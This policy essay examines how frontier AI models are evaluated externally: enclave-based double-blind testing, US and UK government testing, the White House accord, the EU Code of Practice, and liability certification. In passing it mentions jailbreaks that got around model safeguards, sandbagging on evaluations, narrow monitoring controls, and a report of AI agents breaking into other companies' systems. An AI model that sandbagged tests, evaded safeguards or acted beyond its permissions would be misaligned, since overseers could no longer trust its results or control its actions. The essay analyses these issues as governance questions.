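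*Hardware attestation* lets outsiders check what software the enclave is running. The chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It then signs the hash with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into that chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. Each party can then compare the hash with that of the software it expects, and send its data only if they match.

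Attestation doesn't show that the software is harmless. An enclave could prove that it is running a program that copies every question to Google. Somebody therefore has to read the code, which is simple enough when it contains nothing secret. Trask and colleagues describe two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short open program that takes both balances, names the richer person and deletes everything.

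A developer's code for running its model may contain trade secrets, and so may an evaluator's code for grading it. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code but restricts what those parts can do. The hidden parts may call only operations on an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can approve code that it can't fully read.

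The procedure goes as follows:

1. One party launches the enclave and usually pays for it. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
2. Both parties request the signed fingerprint of the software and check it.
3. If their code has to fit closely together, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the questions to work with.
4. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads its questions and test code. Both use encrypted connections.
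5. Each side reviews the other's code, with any redactions. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, which releases the results to whichever party they chose in advance.
7. The parties shut the enclave down.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, had rehearsed this kind of test in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, which anyone can download, and questions from a public biology dataset, so neither side risked revealing anything confidential. MINT Research reports that the sample was five rows of data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a run time of under two hours, while MINT Research gives 1 minute 11 seconds for transferring the assets and running the computation. The two figures probably cover different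 parts of the process.

The 2026 pilot used assets that both sides wanted to protect. Google DeepMind supplied the Gemini model, and OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that handles uploads and approvals. MLCommons, an industry consortium, supplied questions from the reserve set of its safety test, AILuminate. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026.

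The evaluation ran on a single NVIDIA H100 processor in Google's cloud. AVERI, which took no payment, encrypted the questions and decrypted the answers, which its own staff graded. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. AVERI did give Google a confidential report on how the model had done, with written findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research.

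Singapore's AI safety institute separately tested the same model with its own private questions, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. A government can use this arrangement to test a foreign company's model without revealing its concerns to the company.

Neither test produced a published safety score for Gemini, and the technical report doesn't give the number of questions, the run time or the cost. It says the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work, but this figure comes from NVIDIA's measurements of its own chips, not from the pilot. Trask and colleagues say the main burden is now the time people spend on legal agreements and reviewing code.

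The choice of model also made the pilot easier. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the cheapest model in its family and had been generally available for about a year, so a leak would have harmed Google much less than the theft of an unreleased flagship. It also fitted on one processor. The largest models have more than a trillion parameters and would need many processors with encrypted links between them. Trask and colleagues list that setup as future work.

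### Where AVERI still had to trust Google

The pilot fell short of its design because AVERI could not inspect all of the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved operations. Gemini relied on some of Google's proprietary code, and replacing that code with open-source equivalents would have taken too much engineering work. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

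The operating system posed a similar problem. Its source code is public, but building an identical copy to check the fingerprint requires private signing keys. Outsiders therefore had to rely on Google's published fingerprint and an external check of how Google builds the system.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge "places Google in the verification path". An enclave is supposed to protect its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. But here the cloud provider was also the developer being tested, which had the most to gain from seeing the questions.

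The technical report also describes no check that the weights Google loaded into the enclave were the ones it serves to customers. A developer could in theory load a better-behaved version. Evaluators could test for this without revealing the private questions by putting some throwaway questions to both the enclave and the public product and comparing how often each refuses.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), was less cautious, stating that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Google could have seen them, but only by abusing code or services that AVERI had to take on trust. There is no sign that it did, and it would have been foolish to risk a scandal for a few questions used to test an old model. The temptation would be stronger if a model's release depended on the score.

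The technical report isn't an independent check of the pilot either. Trask lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations, and the other contributors all come from organisations that took part.

### Whether it makes joining easier

An enclave gives a developer no more protection than an ordinary test through its API, in which the weights never leave its servers, and it creates a lot of extra work. It is much less risky than handing over the weights, but developers seldom agree to do that. The evaluator gains more from an enclave, especially if it is a government body that would never send classified questions through a company's API. The enclave may therefore do more to meet the evaluator's condition for joining than the developer's.

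The developer can still benefit, because a good score is more convincing if everyone knows the model can't have trained on the questions. The developer may also get access to tests that their owners would otherwise withhold. Keeping the questions secret also lets MLCommons reuse them instead of writing new ones after each test.

None of this reduces the risk of a bad result. Suppose a published test is worth 10 to a developer in credibility, handing over the weights carries an expected loss of 4, and a bad result would mean a loss of 30. If the developer puts the chance of a bad result at 30%, it expects to lose 3 by handing over the weights (10 − 4 − 9). An enclave that removed the whole risk of a leak would turn this into a gain of 1, so the developer would join. A developer that puts the chance at 40% would expect to lose 2 even with a perfect enclave, and would stay out.

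The Gemini pilot avoided this problem by not publishing a score. That was reasonable for a trial of the technology, and everyone presented it as one, so the missing score doesn't suggest that Gemini did badly. But the pilot is therefore no evidence that encryption would persuade a developer to accept an embarrassing public result.

### Which kinds of cheating it prevents

Enclaves help more with the honesty condition, because a developer that can't see the questions can't train on them and so gains less by cheating. In the forum model, halving this gain from 0.35 to 0.175 lowers the minimum penalty needed for honesty from 1.02 to about 0.63, without making mistaken penalties more likely. The threat of expulsion alone still wouldn't be enough to keep developers honest.

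A developer can still train narrowly for the kinds of question it expects, and AILuminate's hazard categories are public, as Truong and colleagues would recommend. The evaluator can discourage this by hiding how much each category counts towards the score. Truong and colleagues cite economic work in which people who are unsure of the weights spread their effort across several measures. In that work, hiding the weights is better than full openness under some conditions.

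An enclave also doesn't stop a developer from taking the test repeatedly and publishing only the best score. Trask and colleagues begin their case for double-blind tests with a developer that tried 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and then published the top scorer. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta. Secret questions would not have prevented this. If 27 equally good versions take a test whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 4 points too high on average. The evaluator would need to publish how many versions it tested, or at least refuse to let the developer choose which results to publish.

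### Question sets and company practice

Double-blind tests work best with a fixed list of questions and a settled grading method. They suit exploratory testing less well, because any new test code needs another round of approval. They would also be awkward for testing agents that browse the web, since the enclave is designed to let nothing out.

Enclaves are a poor way to examine company practice. An enclave can show that a particular program ran on particular data, but it can't show that the developer supplied all its incident records or that the records are accurate. In the Hugging Face review, an enclave could have searched the transcripts OpenAI first provided without revealing them, but it couldn't have detected that hundreds were missing.

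Even a well-designed double-blind evaluation of a model would therefore not replace most of an embedded evaluator's work. But it could take over some of the routine testing, giving the embedded team more time for interviews and logs.

### Giving both secrets to a third party

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a simpler solution: a neutral intermediary, trusted by both sides, that can see the whole evaluation and tell each side what it needs to know. This requires no new technology. Truong and colleagues describe how NIST, the US standards agency, has long done something similar with face recognition. It tests companies' algorithms on data that it keeps secret, often even after the test, and publishes detailed results.

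An intermediary could do much that an enclave can't, such as read all the code, compare the weights with those of the public product, and throw out a faulty question. It could also investigate a strange answer from the model without asking both sides to approve another program.

It would also be an extremely attractive target for thieves, because it would hold the weights of several frontier models. An enclave holds the weights only during the test, and nobody can read them there if it works as intended. Bucknall and colleagues also expect political difficulties, because developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation. A developer worried about a bad result may find an independent body that usually publishes its results, like NIST, more alarming than an enclave whose results go only to people the developer has agreed to.

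The parties could combine the two approaches. They could run the enclave on a cloud that doesn't belong to the developer, so Google would have no part in the verification when Gemini is tested. An independent engineer, bound to secrecy, could read any remaining proprietary code and tell the evaluator whether that code could send anything out of the enclave. The engineer would see some trade secrets but would not need to hold the weights or the questions.

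## Government testing by invitation

NIST, which tests face recognition on secret data, also houses the US government's evaluator of frontier models. This small unit was the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Like private evaluators, CAISI depends on developers' consent, but it is part of a government that can pressure developers in other ways.

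### What developers give the two institutes

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, after CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

Developers give CAISI access to models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and CAISI can keep testing after release. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of models still unreleased. The stated purposes are to help developers improve their products voluntarily and to keep the government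 informed about AI capabilities and foreign competition. The notice mentions no minimum testing time, no duty to publish and no power to delay a release.

CAISI used to publish some of its findings but has stopped, and in August Congress began asking why, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director.

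That counterpart, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also gets models before release under voluntary agreements. Ministers describe its job as finding weaknesses so that developers can fix them before wide use, and don't claim that it can stop a release. AISI does publish findings, and its first Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of testing. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though they could still get past every system's safeguards.

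A developer risks less by testing with CAISI because the results now stay between it and the government, but this also means that a good result does nothing for its reputation with customers. Its reasons for joining therefore have to come from how the government itself can help or harm it.

### What only a government can offer

Intelligence agencies know which methods foreign hackers use and which government systems are weak, so they can write tests that a nonprofit couldn't. Governments can also act on the results. If a test shows that a model can break into hospital software, a private evaluator can warn the hospitals, but a government can coordinate the repairs before the model is released.

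The government's goodwill also matters to developers, especially those that want government contracts or permission to sell abroad. In 2026 OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This suggests it saw some benefit in the testing, though it may also have preferred a tester it already knew to an unfamiliar one.

### The June order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its stated aim is to harden public and private computer systems while keeping America's lead in AI. The order covers advanced cyber capabilities and not, for example, a model's knowledge of biology. It has three main parts:

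- Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property protections.
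- Developers and the government choose those partners together.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An independent evaluation often needs 20 working days, according to the AEF-1 standard. Thirty days include about 21 working days, while 14 days would have included only 10. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still stay within the framework.

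Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and kept it confidential. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that Microsoft and Nvidia would also be told the details. A developer that wasn't briefed wouldn't know the terms, so it couldn't tell whether its condition for joining was met.

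GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports that, according to people familiar with the discussions, the government would review only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying code to themselves. This is a strange gap for a security scheme, because a company can withdraw a closed model if a problem turns up later but can't recall downloaded copies of an open one.

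### How voluntary it was

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration imposed export controls, which don't require a developer's consent, on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the company's most advanced model. Anthropic had to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, so it switched both models off for customers.

The government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the abilities of the less restricted Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic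 meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic may have been willing to do most of this anyway, but it agreed while its best products were off the market.

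That same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best way to release the model more widely within weeks, but it objected to the process becoming "the long-term default" (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). Altman wrote that he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

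Officials continued to call participation voluntary. One told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. However, Lutnick had said in June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The official may have been right about the law, but a developer that had watched Anthropic lose nearly three weeks of sales would think hard before refusing a request.

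A threat like this gives developers a reason to join only if joining protects them from it. Suppose that submitting a model costs a developer the equivalent of 5 days' sales, and an export order costs it 19. If the chance of an order is 40% for developers that refuse and 10% for those that join, joining saves 5.7 days' sales on average, which is more than it costs. If joining only reduces the chance to 20%, it saves 3.8, which is less than it costs. A government therefore weakens the incentive to join when it restricts tested models unpredictably. Britain's AISI had access to Mythos and Fable before their release, a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This access didn't spare Anthropic from restrictions.

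The threat also affects how honestly developers take part in testing. Crossing the NSA's threshold may slow a launch and give the developer less say over its first customers, so developers have the same incentive to underperform as Tian's sandbagging agent. But a developer that cheats could lose more from a single export order than membership in a private scheme is worth.

### What the secrecy costs

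Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman volunteered in September that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". Outsiders can't tell from this whether Astra did well or what would count as doing well.

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that this secrecy defeats the purpose of evaluation. People want a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and they can't rely on one if they don't know the criteria, the evaluators or the reasons for a decision. They may suspect that a company got approval through political connections, or that officials restricted a model to punish its maker. He accepts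 that details useful to attackers should stay secret, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria.

Opposition to the secrecy crosses party lines. The 28 groups that signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. The signatories warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and could help the big firms capture their regulator.

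Londoño understates the case for secrecy on one point. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune its model to score just below it, so the government has good reason to hide the threshold as well as the questions. This doesn't justify hiding which companies are eligible, how long testing takes or what happens after a bad result. The government could publish all of that and keep the test classified, much as the College Board does with the SAT.

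Secrecy also prevents unravelling, because customers don't know which developers refused. Developers then join to please or appease the government, which doesn't necessarily give them a reason to be safer.

### Britain loses access and regains it

AISI's position is weaker because no major developer is based in Britain. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

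Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, but that statement does not explain the restriction. It seems unlikely that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its recently published account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, because Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the US and had itself disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems.

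A more likely explanation is that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported later that month, citing Politico's sources. The request reportedly affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model and that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. AISI had tested Astra before its release only weeks earlier, which is consistent with the official's account if the US had already finished its own review.

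On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. AISI was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

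A foreign institute needs more than the developer's consent, because the developer's own government can object. Even a short American review can use up much of the time before launch, leaving AISI to test in a hurry or after the release. The public loses most, because AISI still publishes findings and CAISI doesn't.

### A one-page accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is much less demanding for developers. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

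The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee it all. The auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

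But the company decides what each control is intended to do. If it designs a monitoring system to check 1% of its agents' actions, and the system does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works. A useful audit would also assess whether 1% is enough, which the accord does not require or forbid.

The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It also leaves open how much access auditors get, who may read or redact their reports, how often audits take place and what happens to a company that breaks its promise. Trump called the accord morally binding. A developer could meet the auditor clause with a team like METR's at Anthropic or with a consultant who reads a few documents each year.

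Terms this loose make it easy to join, so a signature is weak evidence that a company is careful. Careless developers would sign too, since signing brings some goodwill and requires almost nothing of them. The accord could even weaken stricter schemes if customers come to treat every "external auditor" as equivalent.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually fill some of the gaps. These meetings could also expose them to lawsuits, because plaintiffs have already sued the companies on antitrust grounds for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Rivals that jointly set the terms of their own audits might also choose terms that suit the least willing among them.

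The companies agreed to their first deadlines at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. They are to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. These dates are an improvement because journalists can ask each company in January whom it has hired. They can also ask what the auditor may see and publish, but the companies have not promised to answer.

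## Legal rewards for joining

The White House accord has no legal force, so a company gains little more than goodwill by keeping it. A statute can do more to meet the joining condition, either by making it worse to stay outside the scheme or by making membership more valuable, for instance by reducing what a certified developer pays when sued.

In the forum model, these changes raise *V* (the value of membership) or lower *U* (the outside option). A 0.10 change of either kind increases the largest penalty honest developers will tolerate from 4.67 to 6.33. The minimum penalty needed to deter cheating stays at 1.02, because members that cheat also get the legal benefits. Legal rewards can therefore persuade developers to join without making them more honest.

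### When the EU Code requires outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but doesn't itself require external evaluation. The requirement for external evaluation comes from a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted to give developers one accepted way to comply with the Act.

The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lists four risks that signatories must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must have qualified outsiders evaluate it for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

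- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment, and nobody may have reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and must not create a materially different route to harm.
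- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. It should rarely cover a new flagship, which normally scores higher than its predecessors. But the developer compares the models itself. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) overstates what the developer has to show when it describes the exempt models as "already proven comparably safe".

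The second exception is easier to abuse. A developer could offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept, such as a veto over the evaluator's findings, and then report that it could not find one. The main protection is that the developer must justify the exception to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, there were earlier discussions about removing external evaluation from the Code altogether. The think tank interface had recommended third-party assessment by default, with exemptions only after a failed four-week search, and the final text is close to that.

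### What evaluators get under the Code

Under the Code, evaluators should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model's raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The drafters suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. OpenAI signed the Code, but SecureBio got only four days with Astra. The 20 days are an example rather than a fixed minimum, and other evaluators may have had longer, so this doesn't prove a breach.

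Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the questions and answers from external tests without the evaluator's permission. This addresses the same worry as Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot, though evaluators have to trust signatories to keep the promise.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Except in unusual circumstances, they also may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. OpenAI's 2025 contract, by contrast, required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing anything.

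The 30-day limit applies to testing after release. The Code leaves more to the contract for testing before release, because developers must give the AI Office any available external reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow.

The developer sends the AI Office its own report on the model, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets a summary at most. The developer has less to lose by being candid, because it can explain a risk to the regulator without revealing it to rivals. But candour also does less for its reputation, because customers can't read the full report.

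The full assessment, including external evaluation, has to happen before a model goes on the market, so a model that a company uses only internally seems to be exempt. That is a large gap, because it leaves out research models like the main one in the Hugging Face attack.

### Who signed and what refusing costs

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains all of the code's provisions on external evaluation. It must therefore show in other ways that it meets the EU AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

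Meta refused to sign the EU Commission's AI Code, arguing that signing would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories either.

Signing is a poor guide to a company's willingness to face outside testing. Meta refused to sign but let METR test its internal models a few months later, while xAI signed but did not appear in METR's joint report.

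Companies that refuse to sign the Code of Practice must still obey the AI Act, whose obligations for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026 for new models and will gain it in August 2027 for older ones, according to the timetable in the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), Meta and other non-signatories must report their safety measures and show that these are adequate, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. The AI Office may also ask them more often for information and for access to evaluate their models. A developer that refuses to sign to avoid outside testing might therefore be tested by the regulator instead.

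The Commission's oversight of signatories focuses on whether they keep to the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing is also attractive partly because refusing is unpleasant. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which was an exaggeration, since Meta refused.

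It is hard to say how much testing the Code has added. Several of the largest signatories were already using outside evaluators, and they signed a year before the Commission had enforcement powers. Because they can withdraw at any time, the legal reward has to remain valuable enough to keep them, especially after the AI Office first uses the Code to criticise a developer.

### Certificates that help in court

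American states have relied more on rewards. Under the model Fathom promotes, a government sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations, which compete to check whether developers achieve them. The idea draws on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's work on what she calls "regulatory markets". Supporters argue that private bodies understand the technology better than legislators and can update their standards faster, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which criticises the idea.

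Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* (2026) lists competitive advantage, insurance coverage and protection from lawsuits as possible incentives for developers. Panellists at Fathom's February 2026 workshop said that industry demand for independent assurance was not yet strong. This claim is more credible because Fathom reported it despite wanting the market to grow. The limited demand suggests that competitive advantage alone isn't bringing in many developers.

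Protection from lawsuits can take several forms. Someone who sues over harm from a model may have to prove that its developer failed to take reasonable care. Full immunity would block the lawsuit. A *rebuttable presumption* would make the court assume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The weakest protection would let the developer show the court its certificate as one piece of evidence.

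Connecticut chose something close to the weakest form. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations for a pilot programme. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* describes the pilot as four years long and the first of its kind in any state. Legislators first put the pilot in SB 5, then replaced it with "substantially similar" provisions in HB 5222, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

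According to BABL AI, under the SB 5 version a developer could use its verification as evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not in cases brought by the state. The verification might persuade a jury, but the plaintiff could still argue that the verifier had missed the problem.

Researchers at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent and whether to recognise other states' certificates. Recognition by other states could matter greatly to developers, because people can sue them in many states and Connecticut is small.

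### What became of SB 813

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to the legislature's record as reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The Institute for Law & AI, however, wrote that SB 813 had failed and that it would have shielded certified developers from liability.

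Legislators did, however, remove the shield. In an early version, the attorney general would have approved the certifiers, and a developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury would have had a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. A later version would have set separate standards for minimum legal compliance and for advanced safety, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The advanced standard could have helped careful developers stand out, but it isn't in the final law either.

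The final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency, by 1 January 2028, to set criteria for approving verification organisations and procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports. Developers do not have to hire these organisations. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard the agency identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

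Under this wording, a developer could tell a jury that it had commissioned an audit even if the auditor found serious problems. The injured person's lawyers would presumably ask for the report, and if it contained warnings that the developer had ignored, the audit would do the developer more harm than good. The law therefore offers a modest benefit that only careful developers can count on.

### When liability relief separates the careful from the careless

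Legal relief can appeal more to careless developers than to careful ones. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs it $1 billion in court, and a careless developer has a 5% chance. Their expected annual liabilities are $20 million and $50 million. A certificate that halved these liabilities would reduce them by $10 million and $25 million.

A strict certifier can reverse this. Suppose it passes the careful developer 90% of the time and the careless one 20% of the time, and each attempt costs $6 million in testing, staff time and delay. The careful developer expects to save $9 million, so it gains $3 million by applying. The careless one expects to save only $5 million, which is less than the cost of an attempt, so it does not apply. For comparison with the assumed $6 million, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000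 in computing credits alone, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

| Expected gain from applying, after costs | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict certifier | $3 million | −$1 million |
| Lax certifier that passes everyone | $4 million | $19 million |
| Lax certifier, after courts lose trust in it | −$2 million | $4 million |

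With a lax certifier, both developers apply and both pass, so the certificate no longer distinguishes them. The careless developer gains almost five times as much as the careful one. It would apply to any certifier that gave it more than a 24% chance of passing, so certifiers don't have to be very lax for the system to fail. Since developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, certifiers would be under pressure to be lax.

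The last row shows what could happen once judges and juries notice. If the certificate reduces liability by only a fifth, the careful developer saves $4 million, less than the cost of applying, and drops out. The careless one saves $10 million and stays, so the certificate would become a sign of carelessness instead of care.

The reward also has to be fairly large. Even with the strict certifier, the careful developer breaks even only if the certificate cuts its liability by a third. Nobody knows how much a certificate will reduce liability in Connecticut or California, but evidence that a jury is free to disregard could easily reduce it by less than a third. A developer might still join to help its reputation.

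A larger reward can discourage precautions. Suppose that a $7 million precaution would reduce the careful developer's chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Without a certificate, the precaution is worth buying because it saves the developer $10 million in expected liability. A certificate that halves liability cuts that saving to $5 million, which gives the developer a financial reason to skip the precaution. Certifiers would then have to require such precautions, which they can do only if they know about them.

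### Making refusal illegal

Law can also remove developers' option to avoid external evaluation. Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement that starts in 2028. U.S. House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verification organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Until it passes, the bill affects only developers' expectations.

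The prospect of compulsory audits may still change what developers do. A company that expects them in 2028 has less to lose by starting earlier, because it will have to organise its records for an auditor anyway. It may also want to influence the standards while they are still being developed. California's law requires the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. But a company might also put off an audit this year to avoid setting an expensive precedent for the compulsory ones.

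The numerical example provides the best argument for a mandate. When the certifier is strict, the reward works as intended and the careless developer stays out, but that is the company the public most needs inspected. An expected fine of more than $1 million for refusing would bring it in without making the test easier. It would probably fail, and the public would benefit from knowing that.

Under a mandate, evaluators would also no longer have to earn their next invitation, a pressure that METR admitted had affected its report on the Hugging Face attack. A mandate would cover rival developers that prefer to stay out, as Amodei had asked. Guaranteed demand for evaluations would also give new evaluators the confidence to enter the market, as interface argued. This might solve the weak demand that Fathom's panellists described.

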